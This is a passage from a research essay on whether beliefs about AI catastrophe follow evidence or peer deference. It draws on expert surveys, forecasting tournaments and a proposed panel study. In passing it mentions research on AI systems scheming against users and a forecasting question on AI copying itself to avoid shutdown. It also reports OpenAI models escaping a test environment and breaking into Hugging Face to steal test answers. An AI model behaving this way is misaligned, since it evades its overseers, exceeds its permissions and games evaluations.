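A skeptic could use the same reasoning to argue that people worry about AI because they don't know enough machine learning. Experts who knew more about Markov random fields, an advanced topic in machine learning, were more likely to say that human-level AI is too far away to worry about (a correlation of 0.28). Neither correlation shows whether the knowledge or the opinion came first. Most experts (77 per cent) thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, and familiarity with safety terms was almost unrelated to whether they held this view.

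Field ran one test that could separate learning from self-selection. Each expert read a short text chosen at random, either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that didn't mention catastrophe. Opinions barely changed, and the warnings had no clear effect. This is weak evidence against the idea that learning drives concern, because only 87 people got past this stage and reading for under five minutes is very different from studying a subject. Field takes the result as a sign of settled worldviews, but the experts may have found the excerpts unconvincing.

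### Too few sources?

In 2020 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described how effective altruists' views on AI risk had changed. He remembered a strong feeling a few years earlier that the risk was very high and that powerful AI would probably arrive soon and suddenly, but those views had since softened. He thought new evidence couldn't fully explain the change, because many of the arguments behind it could have been published more than a decade before, and some were. He partly blamed too much deference, and agreed with a colleague that people had underestimated how uncertain and how optimistic prominent members were. If so, some members were deferring to views more confident and pessimistic than those the prominent members held.

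*On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) discussed a post in which Yudkowsky, an especially influential person, said that humanity was almost certain to die soon. The post caused a great stir although it contained no substantial new arguments, and Garfinkel took this as evidence that Yudkowsky's beliefs influence people independently of his reasons. The evidence is suggestive, but people can react strongly to a post without changing their beliefs. Garfinkel also argued that Yudkowsky had a record of dramatic, overconfident predictions, including a youthful one that nanotechnology would soon kill everyone, but admitted that he had cherry-picked the examples.

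In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe overlapping groups that have merged into one community with its own ways of producing knowledge. They examine four of these: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In their account, recruiting people and producing claims reinforce each other. A student might join a reading group, take career advice from the same network, get a job in AI and then read safety papers on the network's forums. At each step she would meet more people who agree with her, and they may have come by the same route.

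Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. (It is also Transformer's main funder.) Safety researchers in the San Francisco area often have friends and partners in their own office or at an AI company. The article also quotes a group of academics who study claims that AI systems scheme against their users. They warn of "groupthink" because a small set of overlapping authors, who already expected such behaviour, wrote most of the papers. Their worry fits what Danchev and colleagues found in biomedicine, where claims from overlapping teams were less likely to replicate. But the academics still take scheming seriously as a risk and are asking for stricter tests, which could settle the question regardless of who runs them.

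### In defence of deferring

Garfinkel himself calls deference natural and rational, particularly for newcomers. He says someone with ten hours to judge a proposed use of nanotechnology shouldn't ignore people who have already thought about it. A critic of his post argued that people should defer more to Yudkowsky than to almost anyone else, at least about which ideas to take seriously. The critic reasoned that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that people who never make bold claims only look more reliable. Garfinkel replied that original thinkers don't necessarily give reliable probabilities, and that it matters whether the risk is 5 or 99 per cent. Both points seem right, because a pioneer can be excellent at identifying which questions to study but poor at answering them.

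Members of the community also disagree a great deal. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, complained that effective altruists at Oxford had expected powerful AI much too late. One of them replied with the results of a 2017 exercise at the Future of Humanity Institute, in which eight people drew their forecasts without seeing each other's. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. If they had simply copied a leader, their dates wouldn't span 55 years. But five of the eight dates fall between 2032 and 2035, and people who work at the same institute could have influenced each other well before the exercise.

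More recently, Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, wrote a post giving about a 6 per cent chance that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027, as the AI company Anthropic had predicted. He thanked Cotra and Kokotajlo, among others, in the post. Open disagreement with a leading company is evidence against strong pressure to conform, but if the same few people comment on everyone's drafts, their mistakes can still spread.

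Some members try to keep opinions from circulating and being counted repeatedly. Greenblatt usually states probabilities close to the ones he would hold without deferring, because he worries about what he calls deference cascades. Including deference makes his forecast somewhat wider, with a later median but also a higher probability of very short timelines, though he thinks the overall difference is small. Luke Muehlhauser also distinguishes his own impression from his overall view in *lukeprog's Quick takes*. His impression since 2010 has been that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone, but his overall view, which partly defers to others, is more agnostic.

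Dellsén's doctor does this when she gives a second opinion. It works only if readers know which kind of number they are getting. Greenblatt acknowledges that it is also hard to do well, because his own impression comes partly from talking to many people. People can also defer to others when they accept an argument. One commenter on Clarke's first post warned that people who think a technical argument has persuaded them may really be trusting the person who made it, and may never hear the counterarguments.

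### Agreement by joining and leaving

A community can come to agree even if no member defers to another. Suppose 10 per cent of 10,000 computer science students are very worried about AI risk. If 4 per cent of the worried students and 0.1 per cent of the others take jobs in AI safety, the field gains 40 worried people and 9 others, so 82 per cent of the recruits are worried. If the second group then shrinks by a third each year, the figure reaches 91 per cent after two years. A survey of the field would find near-consensus even though no student had changed their mind.

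Something like this may explain the shift that Garfinkel remembered. Another researcher replied to him that few individuals had changed their minds. Instead, younger people with a background in machine learning had joined, and they tended to agree with Christiano more than with MIRI. One of those newcomers objected that he and others had started in different subjects and moved into machine learning because they disagreed with MIRI's approach. An outsider who knew only the newcomers' views and jobs could not have told which account was right.

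Employers sometimes deliberately hire people who are worried about AI. After three people left a forecasting organization to start a commercial AI venture, the forum user casebash argued in *casebash's Shortform* that such organizations should be more careful about whom they hire. The argument is understandable, since people share information with forecasters trusting that nobody will use it to speed up AI. But if forecasting organizations hired only worried people, outsiders would learn very little from their agreement that AI is dangerous.

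Funders can push a field towards more or less concern about AI risk. Yudkowsky complained that Open Philanthropy had favoured people who were not worried enough. He believes that before ChatGPT its grants depended on the view that powerful AI was probably more than 30 years away and had less than a 10 per cent chance of ending in ruin. In his view, allowing staff to argue otherwise didn't matter unless dissenters also controlled some of the money. The Oxford forecasts count against part of his account, but they don't show who decided on grants.

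Money can also bring in people who don't share the funder's beliefs. Ahmed, in an interview with Hendrix in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), describes computer science professors who accepted grants from a fund linked to effective altruism to free themselves from teaching, without looking into the ideas behind the money. She has also met people who wear the movement's merchandise and say they like the community but don't agree with all its ideas. Counting grants or members would therefore overstate how many people share the movement's beliefs.

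### Skeptics and company staff

Social and career pressures can also shape skeptics' beliefs. Until recently, most academics dismissed research on controlling advanced AI as "very fringe", the computer scientist David Krueger told Transformer. Doctoral students who worried about advanced AI therefore had a good reason to keep quiet, while others could adopt the general view without examining it. Field didn't ask academics whom they defer to, so nobody can say whether those who call the risk overstated reached that view themselves or picked it up from colleagues.

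Critics of the AI safety community can be insular as well. Ahmed and colleagues published their paper in a special issue whose editors had looked for work on power in the AI industry that was struggling to get published. The editors said earlier reviewers had objected to some of the papers as too negative about the community, which suggests that these authors also faced pressure. The authors then reviewed each other's papers. That doesn't make their findings wrong, but they would surely mention it if safety researchers had reviewed each other's work in this way.

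Large surveys of AI researchers reach beyond both camps, but their results are easy to overinterpret. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in mid-2024. About 3 per cent named existential risk, meaning a catastrophe such as extinction, as their greatest worry. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the AI safety community's priorities, but someone can take a risk seriously without ranking it first. Field cites another large survey in which roughly 40 per cent of researchers gave more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes. A low figure also doesn't show that researchers formed their views independently, since people who read the same journals and work in the same departments may share a lack of worry as easily as they share a worry.

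In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI. This may be because they know the technology better. They may also have taken those jobs because they weren't worried, or find it uncomfortable to think their work is dangerous.

Public statements by company staff are a poor guide to which of these is true. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Another former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. Company leaders do warn of catastrophe, but Transformer argues that such warnings can also help the companies by presenting them as the responsible ones to build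 the technology.

Staying in a job building AI doesn't show that someone is unworried about its risks. Qureshi writes that some researchers think their technology might kill everyone and are building it anyway. The remark comes from Qureshi's introduction to an interview with Jasmine Sun, a journalist who has reported on AI companies from the inside.

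## Whether AI risk forecasts respond to events or to peers

A researcher can study what changes a person's mind about AI risk by asking her for a probability, then asking again after something has happened or after she has heard other people's views. Her job and friends don't show this. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, has run several projects of this kind, and in one it also asked people to say in advance what would change their minds.

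### Months of argument, little movement

In the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions) forecast threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

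Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk, so the institute ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what divides them and what evidence would settle it. There were 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists recommended the concerned participants. For eight weeks, both groups read, made forecasts, and argued on a forum and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

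The project's main question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The gap narrowed almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, although the one-sided shift looks like the result of persuasion by the skeptics. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one now thought AI more likely to take control without causing a catastrophe of this kind, and one gave no reason.

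These explanations fit a response to events better than they fit conformity. One participant lowered their estimate from 60 to 30 per cent, partly because of growing public awareness and a public statement by most of the leading figures in AI. The statement was presumably the one-sentence warning about extinction that hundreds of researchers and executives signed that May. Someone copying the leaders' worry would have raised their estimate after reading it. Still, people don't always know why they changed their minds, and eight weeks with skeptics may have made good news easier to believe.

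The lack of convergence doesn't show that the participants thought independently. In the update equation, the pull from the opposing camp was weak, but the pull from each person's own camp could still have been strong. Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs. About 34 per cent reported a shift, 24 per cent reported none, and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

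### How much an answer would change a forecast

The collaboration's main task was to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view on a larger question. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which will have answers by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely a catastrophe would be in that case. Rosenberg and colleagues then scored each question by its value of information, which is how far a person expects their belief to move when they learn the answer.

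In their example, Alice thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. She also thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down, and she would raise her estimate to 28 per cent if it did. To be consistent, she must lower it to 15.7 per cent if it doesn't, because 0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 = 20. The score is:

value of information = 0.35 × D(28%, 20%) + 0.65 × D(15.7%, 20%)

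D measures how much better she should expect the new probability to score than the old one, if the new one is right:

D(new, old) = new × log(new ÷ old) + (1 − new) × log((1 − new) ÷ (1 − old))

With logarithms to base 10, the two values of D are about 0.0080 and 0.0027, so the question is worth 0.0045. Finding out for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217 to Alice. The question gives her 2.1 per cent of that, which made it a good question by the project's standards.

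The percentage makes the two groups comparable even though a skeptic who is already 99.9 per cent sure has little left to learn. If her estimate is 0.1 per cent, she can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later raising it to 1 per cent. A skeptic who expects her view to change little may therefore still be willing to follow the evidence.

### Each group would listen to its own experts

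Of the questions due to be answered by 2030, the most informative for skeptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. For the concerned group, it was whether respected alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would become less worried. The table compares these questions with one about a test of AI capabilities.

| Question for 2030 | Group | Chance of "yes" | Risk if "yes" | Risk if "no" | Share of maximum value |
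|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the median superforecaster put the risk at 5% or more? | Skeptics | 5% | 1.00% | 0.02% | 1.15% |
| | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 0.43% |
| Will three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate has halved? | Skeptics | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0% |
| | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 2.43% |
| Will METR or a similar group find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown? | Skeptics | 1% | 1.00% | 0.10% | 0.90% |
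| | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1.35% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the rows don't balance as Alice's numbers do.)

Seven of the nine skeptics who responded to the question about alignment researchers said its answer would not change their estimate. One said these researchers seemed to think very differently, so if they weren't convincing now, there was little reason to follow them when they changed their minds.

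The zero in the table doesn't necessarily show distrust, because the two questions about people are not symmetrical. One is whether superforecasters will become more worried, and the other is whether alignment researchers will become less worried. A skeptic whose estimate is 0.1 per cent has almost no room to become less worried. Suppose she gave the second question a 3 per cent chance of "yes" and would halve her own estimate if that happened. The question would still score only about 0.06 per cent of the maximum, far below the 1.15 per cent for the question about superforecasters.

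Events also mattered nearly as much as peers by this measure. For the concerned group, a war between major powers scored 2.04 per cent, not far behind the question about alignment researchers. For skeptics, the METR question scored 0.90 per cent. (On the raw score, which Rosenberg and colleagues used for their ranking, the question about superforecasters was about 22 times as informative to skeptics as the next one.) But some questions that seem to be about events also depended on peers' opinions. The skeptics' second-ranked question was whether a panel of superforecasters would judge that a technology capable of causing human extinction existed by 2100. One of the concerned group's top five was whether someone would find a solution to alignment that should work in principle, as judged by experts the group chose.

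The METR question would bring the two sides closer together than any other question, but only slightly. In a typical pair, the concerned participant's forecast was 22.9 per cent and the skeptic's was 0.2 per cent. A "yes" would widen the gap to about 30 percentage points, because the concerned participant would become more worried while the skeptic would barely move, and a "no" would narrow it to about 19 points. On average, weighted by how likely the pair thought each answer was, the gap would shrink by about 5 per cent. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain even after a clear result from a test that both sides considered relevant.

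### Why peers' opinions can matter without any conformity

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest two reasons why forecasts depended on peers. One is normative influence, which they take to include deferring to peers. The other, which they think more likely, is informational influence: if people with good judgment have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen surprising new evidence. They leave separating the two to future work. They also define the two differently from Deutsch and Gerard, who count deferring to peers because they are usually right as informational.

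A person could give these answers without being influenced by anyone. Suppose a skeptic ignores other people's opinions. She thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will cause a frightening accident by 2030. Such an accident would raise her own estimate of AI risk to 1 per cent and would also alarm other superforecasters. If she learned today that they would be alarmed in 2030, she could infer that the accident was coming. Their change of mind would therefore be an excellent crux for her, but it would not affect her beliefs once she had seen the accident herself.

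The participants' comments suggest that most of them treated each "yes" as a sign of what the world would be like in 2030. The numbers give this reading some support. If the concerned participants had planned to copy the alignment researchers, a typical estimate would have halved from 25 to about 12 per cent. Their median was 6 per cent, as if many were imagining a breakthrough. Skeptics would go only to 1 per cent if superforecasters reached 5 per cent or more, so they wouldn't fully adopt their peers' view either. But at least one concerned participant would have gone from 30 to exactly 15 per cent, which is what copying would produce.

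The skeptics' indifference to alignment researchers is harder to explain by evidence alone. Like the economists who rated statements attributed to different names, the skeptics could be judging the researchers' track record or merely disagreeing with them. Measuring peer influence requires knowing what participants would believe if their peers changed their minds and the evidence stayed the same. Nobody asked them this, because each forecast was conditional on the answer to a single question.

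The forecasts were also rough, because there were only 22 participants and they spent no more than ten minutes on each of the questions about peers. On another question, the concerned group considered what they would think if AI caused two disasters, the second deadlier than the first. Their median estimate was 37 per cent after ten minutes and 17 per cent after about an hour. With more time, they came to see the disasters as a reason to worry less, not more, perhaps because people would respond to them. However, the concerned group's top-ranked questions, unlike most of the others, stayed near the top when Rosenberg and colleagues allowed for chance.

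People may also be poor judges of what will change their minds. Concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, but three of them lowered theirs during the project because policymakers were paying more attention. The psychologists in McDiarmid's study accurately predicted how their own views would change, but they were considering replications of specific experiments, with the possible results laid out in advance.

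### Neither side has the better record

Favouring one's own side would make more sense if that side had been more accurate. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Across four AI benchmarks, including this one, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

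The experts were therefore less wrong about AI, but the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology, nuclear weapons and other subjects. These results weren't available in 2023, so they can't justify anyone's choice of whom to trust then.

The institute found almost no correlation between a forecaster's accuracy on these questions and her estimates of long-term risks. The most accurate forecasters did not lean towards one view of AI risk, as they should have if good judgment alone led people to it. This leaves more room for temperament, training or peers to explain why forecasters disagree. It is only weak evidence, though, because skill at predicting the price of hydrogen in 2024 may have little to do with judging whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100.

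The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so the forecasters can't all have been repeating one another. On AI, however, both groups erred in the same direction, so combining their forecasts could not have corrected the error. They might have followed each other, or the record available in 2022 might have been misleading.

### The same people, nine months apart

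The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how 264 experts and superforecasters changed their forecasts between summer 2025 and a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so a change in their average can't come from new members joining. They predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, where level 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity, and level 9 is the technology of a millennium, such as agriculture.

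| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Members of the public, surveyed separately | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved the most, and the gap between them and the experts fell by about half. Either evidence or peer influence could explain this. Superforecasters had underestimated AI by more than the experts had, so they had more to correct. They could also have seen in the institute's published forecasts from the panel that experts expected more from AI, and moved towards them.

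Other answers make it somewhat more likely that superforecasters were responding to evidence. In 2022, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. By spring 2026, the panel's superforecasters expected faster progress than its experts. The median superforecaster thought AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability by 2028, and the median expert thought it would do so by 2030. If superforecasters had only been deferring to experts, their forecasts should have stopped moving once they matched the experts' forecasts. However, the 2022 and 2026 forecasts came from different people answering different questions, and superforecasters may have followed each other.

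The shift was also small. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15 per cent rose and 11 per cent fell by more than a level. Among 264 people, that is roughly 40 rises and 29 falls, a difference chance could easily produce. Some of these large changes probably occurred because participants answered carelessly or interpreted the scale differently the second time.

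The question was about importance, and AI could matter as much as electricity without endangering anyone. In the same survey, 70 per cent of superforecasters expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58 per cent of experts. Both sides in the 2023 collaboration already thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant domains by 2100. Evidence of faster progress can therefore change people's forecasts of AI's abilities without changing their estimates of the danger.

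*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that AI researchers' median date for human-level AI moved from 2061, in a paper published in 2018, to 2047, in a 2023 survey. Researchers may have responded to real progress, or they may have followed an old habit of placing such AI 15 to 25 years in the future. The habit can't explain the whole shift, because 2061 was more than 40 years away in 2018. But 2047 was 24 years away in 2023, and so was the median of 2050 that the institute's panel gave in spring 2026, assuming such AI arrives this century. The surveys define the technology differently, so the match may be a coincidence. If it isn't, experts may agree on a date partly because experts usually give dates about that far away.

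### An hour in a lecture hall

Some people do change their estimates quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Soares, who is president of MIRI and one of the five alignment researchers in the crux question, spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

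About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed anonymous surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most people gave the same answer both times, but 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered them. How much people changed their estimates depended on how well they already knew the arguments.

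| Familiarity before the talk | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

No outside event during that hour could account for the change, so the audience must have responded to the arguments, the speaker or each other. Newcomers should move more than those who knew the subject, whether they are weighing arguments that the others had mostly heard before or deferring to an author whose claims they are less able to check. Anonymous answers reduce the pressure to please the speaker, although Kestin and Soares accept that some may have remained.

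Confidence also rose, most of all among newcomers, and people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. That may be right, but the students in Lorenz and colleagues' experiment became more confident too, even though their group did not become more accurate.

Before the talk, people familiar with the arguments were no more worried than those who weren't. Afterwards, newcomers were more worried than the people who had known the arguments longest. This counts slightly against the idea that newcomers were catching up with what informed people already knew. A persuasive speaker could have this effect briefly, and a survey a few months later would have shown whether it lasted.

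## What a study of conformity in AI risk beliefs would need

Even a follow-up survey of the Harvard audience would not have shown whether the arguments or the speaker persuaded the newcomers. To find out, researchers would have to vary the two separately, among people whose earlier views and social ties they already knew.

### Three numbers from each person

Suppose a team recruits 300 people: 100 researchers who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe, 100 skeptics, and 100 employees of leading AI companies, who may hold either view. It surveys them every three months for two years. The team should use the first survey only to sort people into camps, and measure changes from the second survey onward. Otherwise, someone who overstated her worry by mistake in the first survey would be put in the worried camp, then seem to become less worried when she answered correctly in the second.

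In each survey, participants estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power by 2100. They give three numbers:

- their independent impression
- their overall view, which can take other people's opinions into account
- the median overall view they expect from the rest of the panel

These show how much weight each person admits to putting on their peers:

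stated weight on peers = (overall view − independent impression) ÷ (expected median − independent impression)

Someone with an impression of 10 per cent, an overall view of 16 per cent and an expected median of 30 per cent gives her peers a weight of 0.3. That weight may be reasonable, but it probably understates their influence, since she formed her impression partly by talking to people. The formula is also useless for anyone whose impression is close to the median they expect.

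The wording of the third question matters. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, pick a "rapid" scenario as the best match for AI progress. The average expert answered 23 per cent, which the institute first reported as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. It corrected its report after users of the Effective Altruism Forum objected.

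An expert's forecast of the share of panellists who will pick "rapid" can differ from the probability he gives to rapid progress. An expert who gives rapid progress a 23 per cent chance, and expects every panellist to judge correctly whether it happened, should forecast 23 per cent. Another expert might give it only a 5 per cent chance, but expect 80 per cent of panellists to pick "rapid" if it happens and 20 per cent to pick it if it doesn't. He should also forecast 23 per cent, because 0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 20 = 23.

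The institute's wording was sensible because people may still be arguing in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, but anyone can count the panel's votes and score the predictions. But at least one superforecaster later admitted that he had misread the question. That mistake would ruin the results of a conformity study, because the team needs to compare what people believe with what they think others believe. The team should ask about these on separate screens, and first test the questions on a few people who explain aloud what they think each one means.

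### Testing people against their own predictions

It will be decades before anyone can score a forecast about 2100, and accuracy on short-term questions has so far revealed little about whose long-term forecasts are right. Researchers can still check whether people respond to evidence as they said they would.

Each participant chooses a few events as cruxes and estimates how likely each one is if a catastrophe is coming and if it isn't. The cruxes should mostly concern causes and forecasts, because Truong and colleagues found that disagreements about extinction mostly do.

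Suppose a participant puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20 per cent. She thinks an AI system has a 60 per cent chance of breaking into another company's computers by 2028 if a catastrophe is coming, and a 30 per cent chance if it isn't. If the break-in happens, her odds should double from 1:4 to 1:2, which raises her estimate to 33 per cent. If she goes to 45 per cent instead, those probabilities don't explain the other 12 points, which might come from her colleagues' alarm or from a detail of the break-in that she hadn't foreseen.

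This tests how people respond to evidence, but it doesn't show where their views came from. A participant may have learned from her friends which events are supposed to change her mind.

### Randomising anonymity

In one of the surveys, the team gives a random half of the participants an anonymous form and tells the others that it will publish their answers under their names. The team must do what it tells each group, so everyone has to agree when they join that their answers may be published under their names.

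Some company staff will refuse to answer under their own names, and the team can't leave them out. Suppose 80 of 100 people answer publicly and 24 of them, or 30 per cent, say they are worried. The true figure for all 100 could be anywhere from 24 per cent, if none of the 20 who refused are worried, to 44 per cent, if all of them are.

AI company employees faced a similar choice in July 2026, when they could sign *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about slowing AI development, with or without their names. A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatories on 28 July, including 267 (24 per cent) who were anonymous. Earlier that year, Google and OpenAI staff had signed a letter backing Anthropic in a dispute with the US defense secretary, and Engadget reported that roughly half withheld their names. Perhaps the July letter felt safer because senior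 executives had signed it. But different people signed the two letters, and neither list shows what non-signers believe, so a study would still need random assignment.

Anonymity is hard to provide in a small field. Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety, and the survey asks about five types of employer, four job levels, four bands of experience and three regions. That makes 240 combinations. Each would contain about four people on average, and many would contain only one. A list of someone's collaborators would identify them even more easily.

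The anonymous form should therefore ask only which of the three groups a person belongs to. Because the form is anonymous, the team can't link these answers to the person's earlier answers or social ties. For the rest of the study, the team needs to know who talks to whom, so participants name the people they discuss AI risk with. Those who would rather not could answer a simpler question, like the one in *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. It asked people only once whether their friends and family shared the belief.

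### Changing the name on an argument

No published experiment seems to have shown AI experts the same argument about catastrophic risk under different authors' names. Field randomly assigned experts to read different texts, but each text had its own author. If the experts had reacted more to the excerpt by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, either his name or his argument could have been the cause. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people and found extinction the least effective theme, but it did not compare messengers.

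The closest experiment is Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They gave 2,142 American adults either no message or a message from a scientist or news outlet saying that AI helps or harms the environment. On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive message raised people's view of AI's environmental impact by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and 20.7 when it came from a news outlet. The negative message lowered it by 28.4 and 30.4 points, respectively. The messenger made a significant difference to only one of the many outcomes, the preference for an AI-enabled fridge.

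Names might still matter more to AI experts. The participants in this study were members of the public. The sources also differed little in authority, because the news outlet was reporting what scientists had found. Neither source was a famous person from the reader's own camp or the opposing one.

In the proposed study, a prominent researcher who is worried about AI risk and a prominent skeptic could jointly write several short arguments on narrow points where they agree. Each participant would see only one of the two names on each argument, so no attribution would be false. Another writer should edit the text, because people in a small field may recognise an author's style.

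Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, so the team can't calculate how much weight readers should give an author's name. It can instead plant a checkable mistake, such as a misreported test result, in some of the arguments and see whether readers miss it more often when the named author belongs to their own camp. The authors would have to agree to this, and the team would have to tell participants about the mistake afterwards.

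### Using the events of 2026

Real events could supplement these experiments if the panel were already running when they happened. Three events from the summer of 2026 show how. The details come from Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) and ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026).

| Event | What people learned about AI | What they learned about others' views |
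|---|---|---|
| In July, OpenAI discloses that two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test | What the models could do, and did | Little at first |
| On 28 July, employees of rival AI companies publish *Pacing the Frontier* | Little | Many insiders, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, want the option of slowing AI down |
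| On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a slowdown | Little beyond his account of recent progress | The head of a leading company wants to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly support him |

If evidence mainly drives beliefs about AI risk, estimates should move most after the break-in, but if status does, they should move most after the letter and Amodei's post.

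The events are hard to separate. The letter followed the break-in, which had caused alarm inside and outside the companies, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the momentum for a slowdown to a summer of leaps in AI capabilities. The letter also gives reasons, warning in the text reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. The signatures are also some evidence, since the signatories have seen systems that outsiders haven't.

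Amodei cited the break-in and AI's growing ability to improve itself, and he wrote days after one of his researchers had resigned over safety. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and some critics had dismissed earlier warnings as hype, so a skeptic could reasonably discount his warning. The break-in was also open to interpretation. Some people called it AI going rogue, while OpenAI said its models had gone to extreme lengths to reach a narrow testing goal.

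With a survey every three months, the break-in and the letter would probably both have fallen between the same two surveys, so the team could not have separated their effects. The team could instead assign each participant a random week to answer, so that some would answer between the two events. But with 300 people spread over 13 weeks, only about 23 would answer each week. If estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between two weeks' averages would have a margin of error of about 14 points.

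Using the public list of signatories, the team could also count how many of each participant's contacts signed under their own names, then check whether the views of people with more such contacts shifted further after the letter. It should also check whether those people's views were already shifting faster before the letter, which would point to shared information or outlook rather than conformity. And it should ask about slowing AI separately from the risk of catastrophe. The signatories request tools for slowing AI, but according to an AI policy specialist whom Nolan quotes, many of them don't want a pause.

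### How many people it would take

A list experiment, which asks only how many statements on a list are true, protects participants well but needs far more than 300 people. With 150 in each group and a standard deviation of 1, the 95 per cent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(1/150 + 1/150) = 0.23

That is 23 percentage points. Comparing named and anonymous answers directly is more precise, as the table shows for a view that about 30 per cent of people hold.

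| People in total | Margin, list experiment | Margin, named against anonymous |
|---|---|---|
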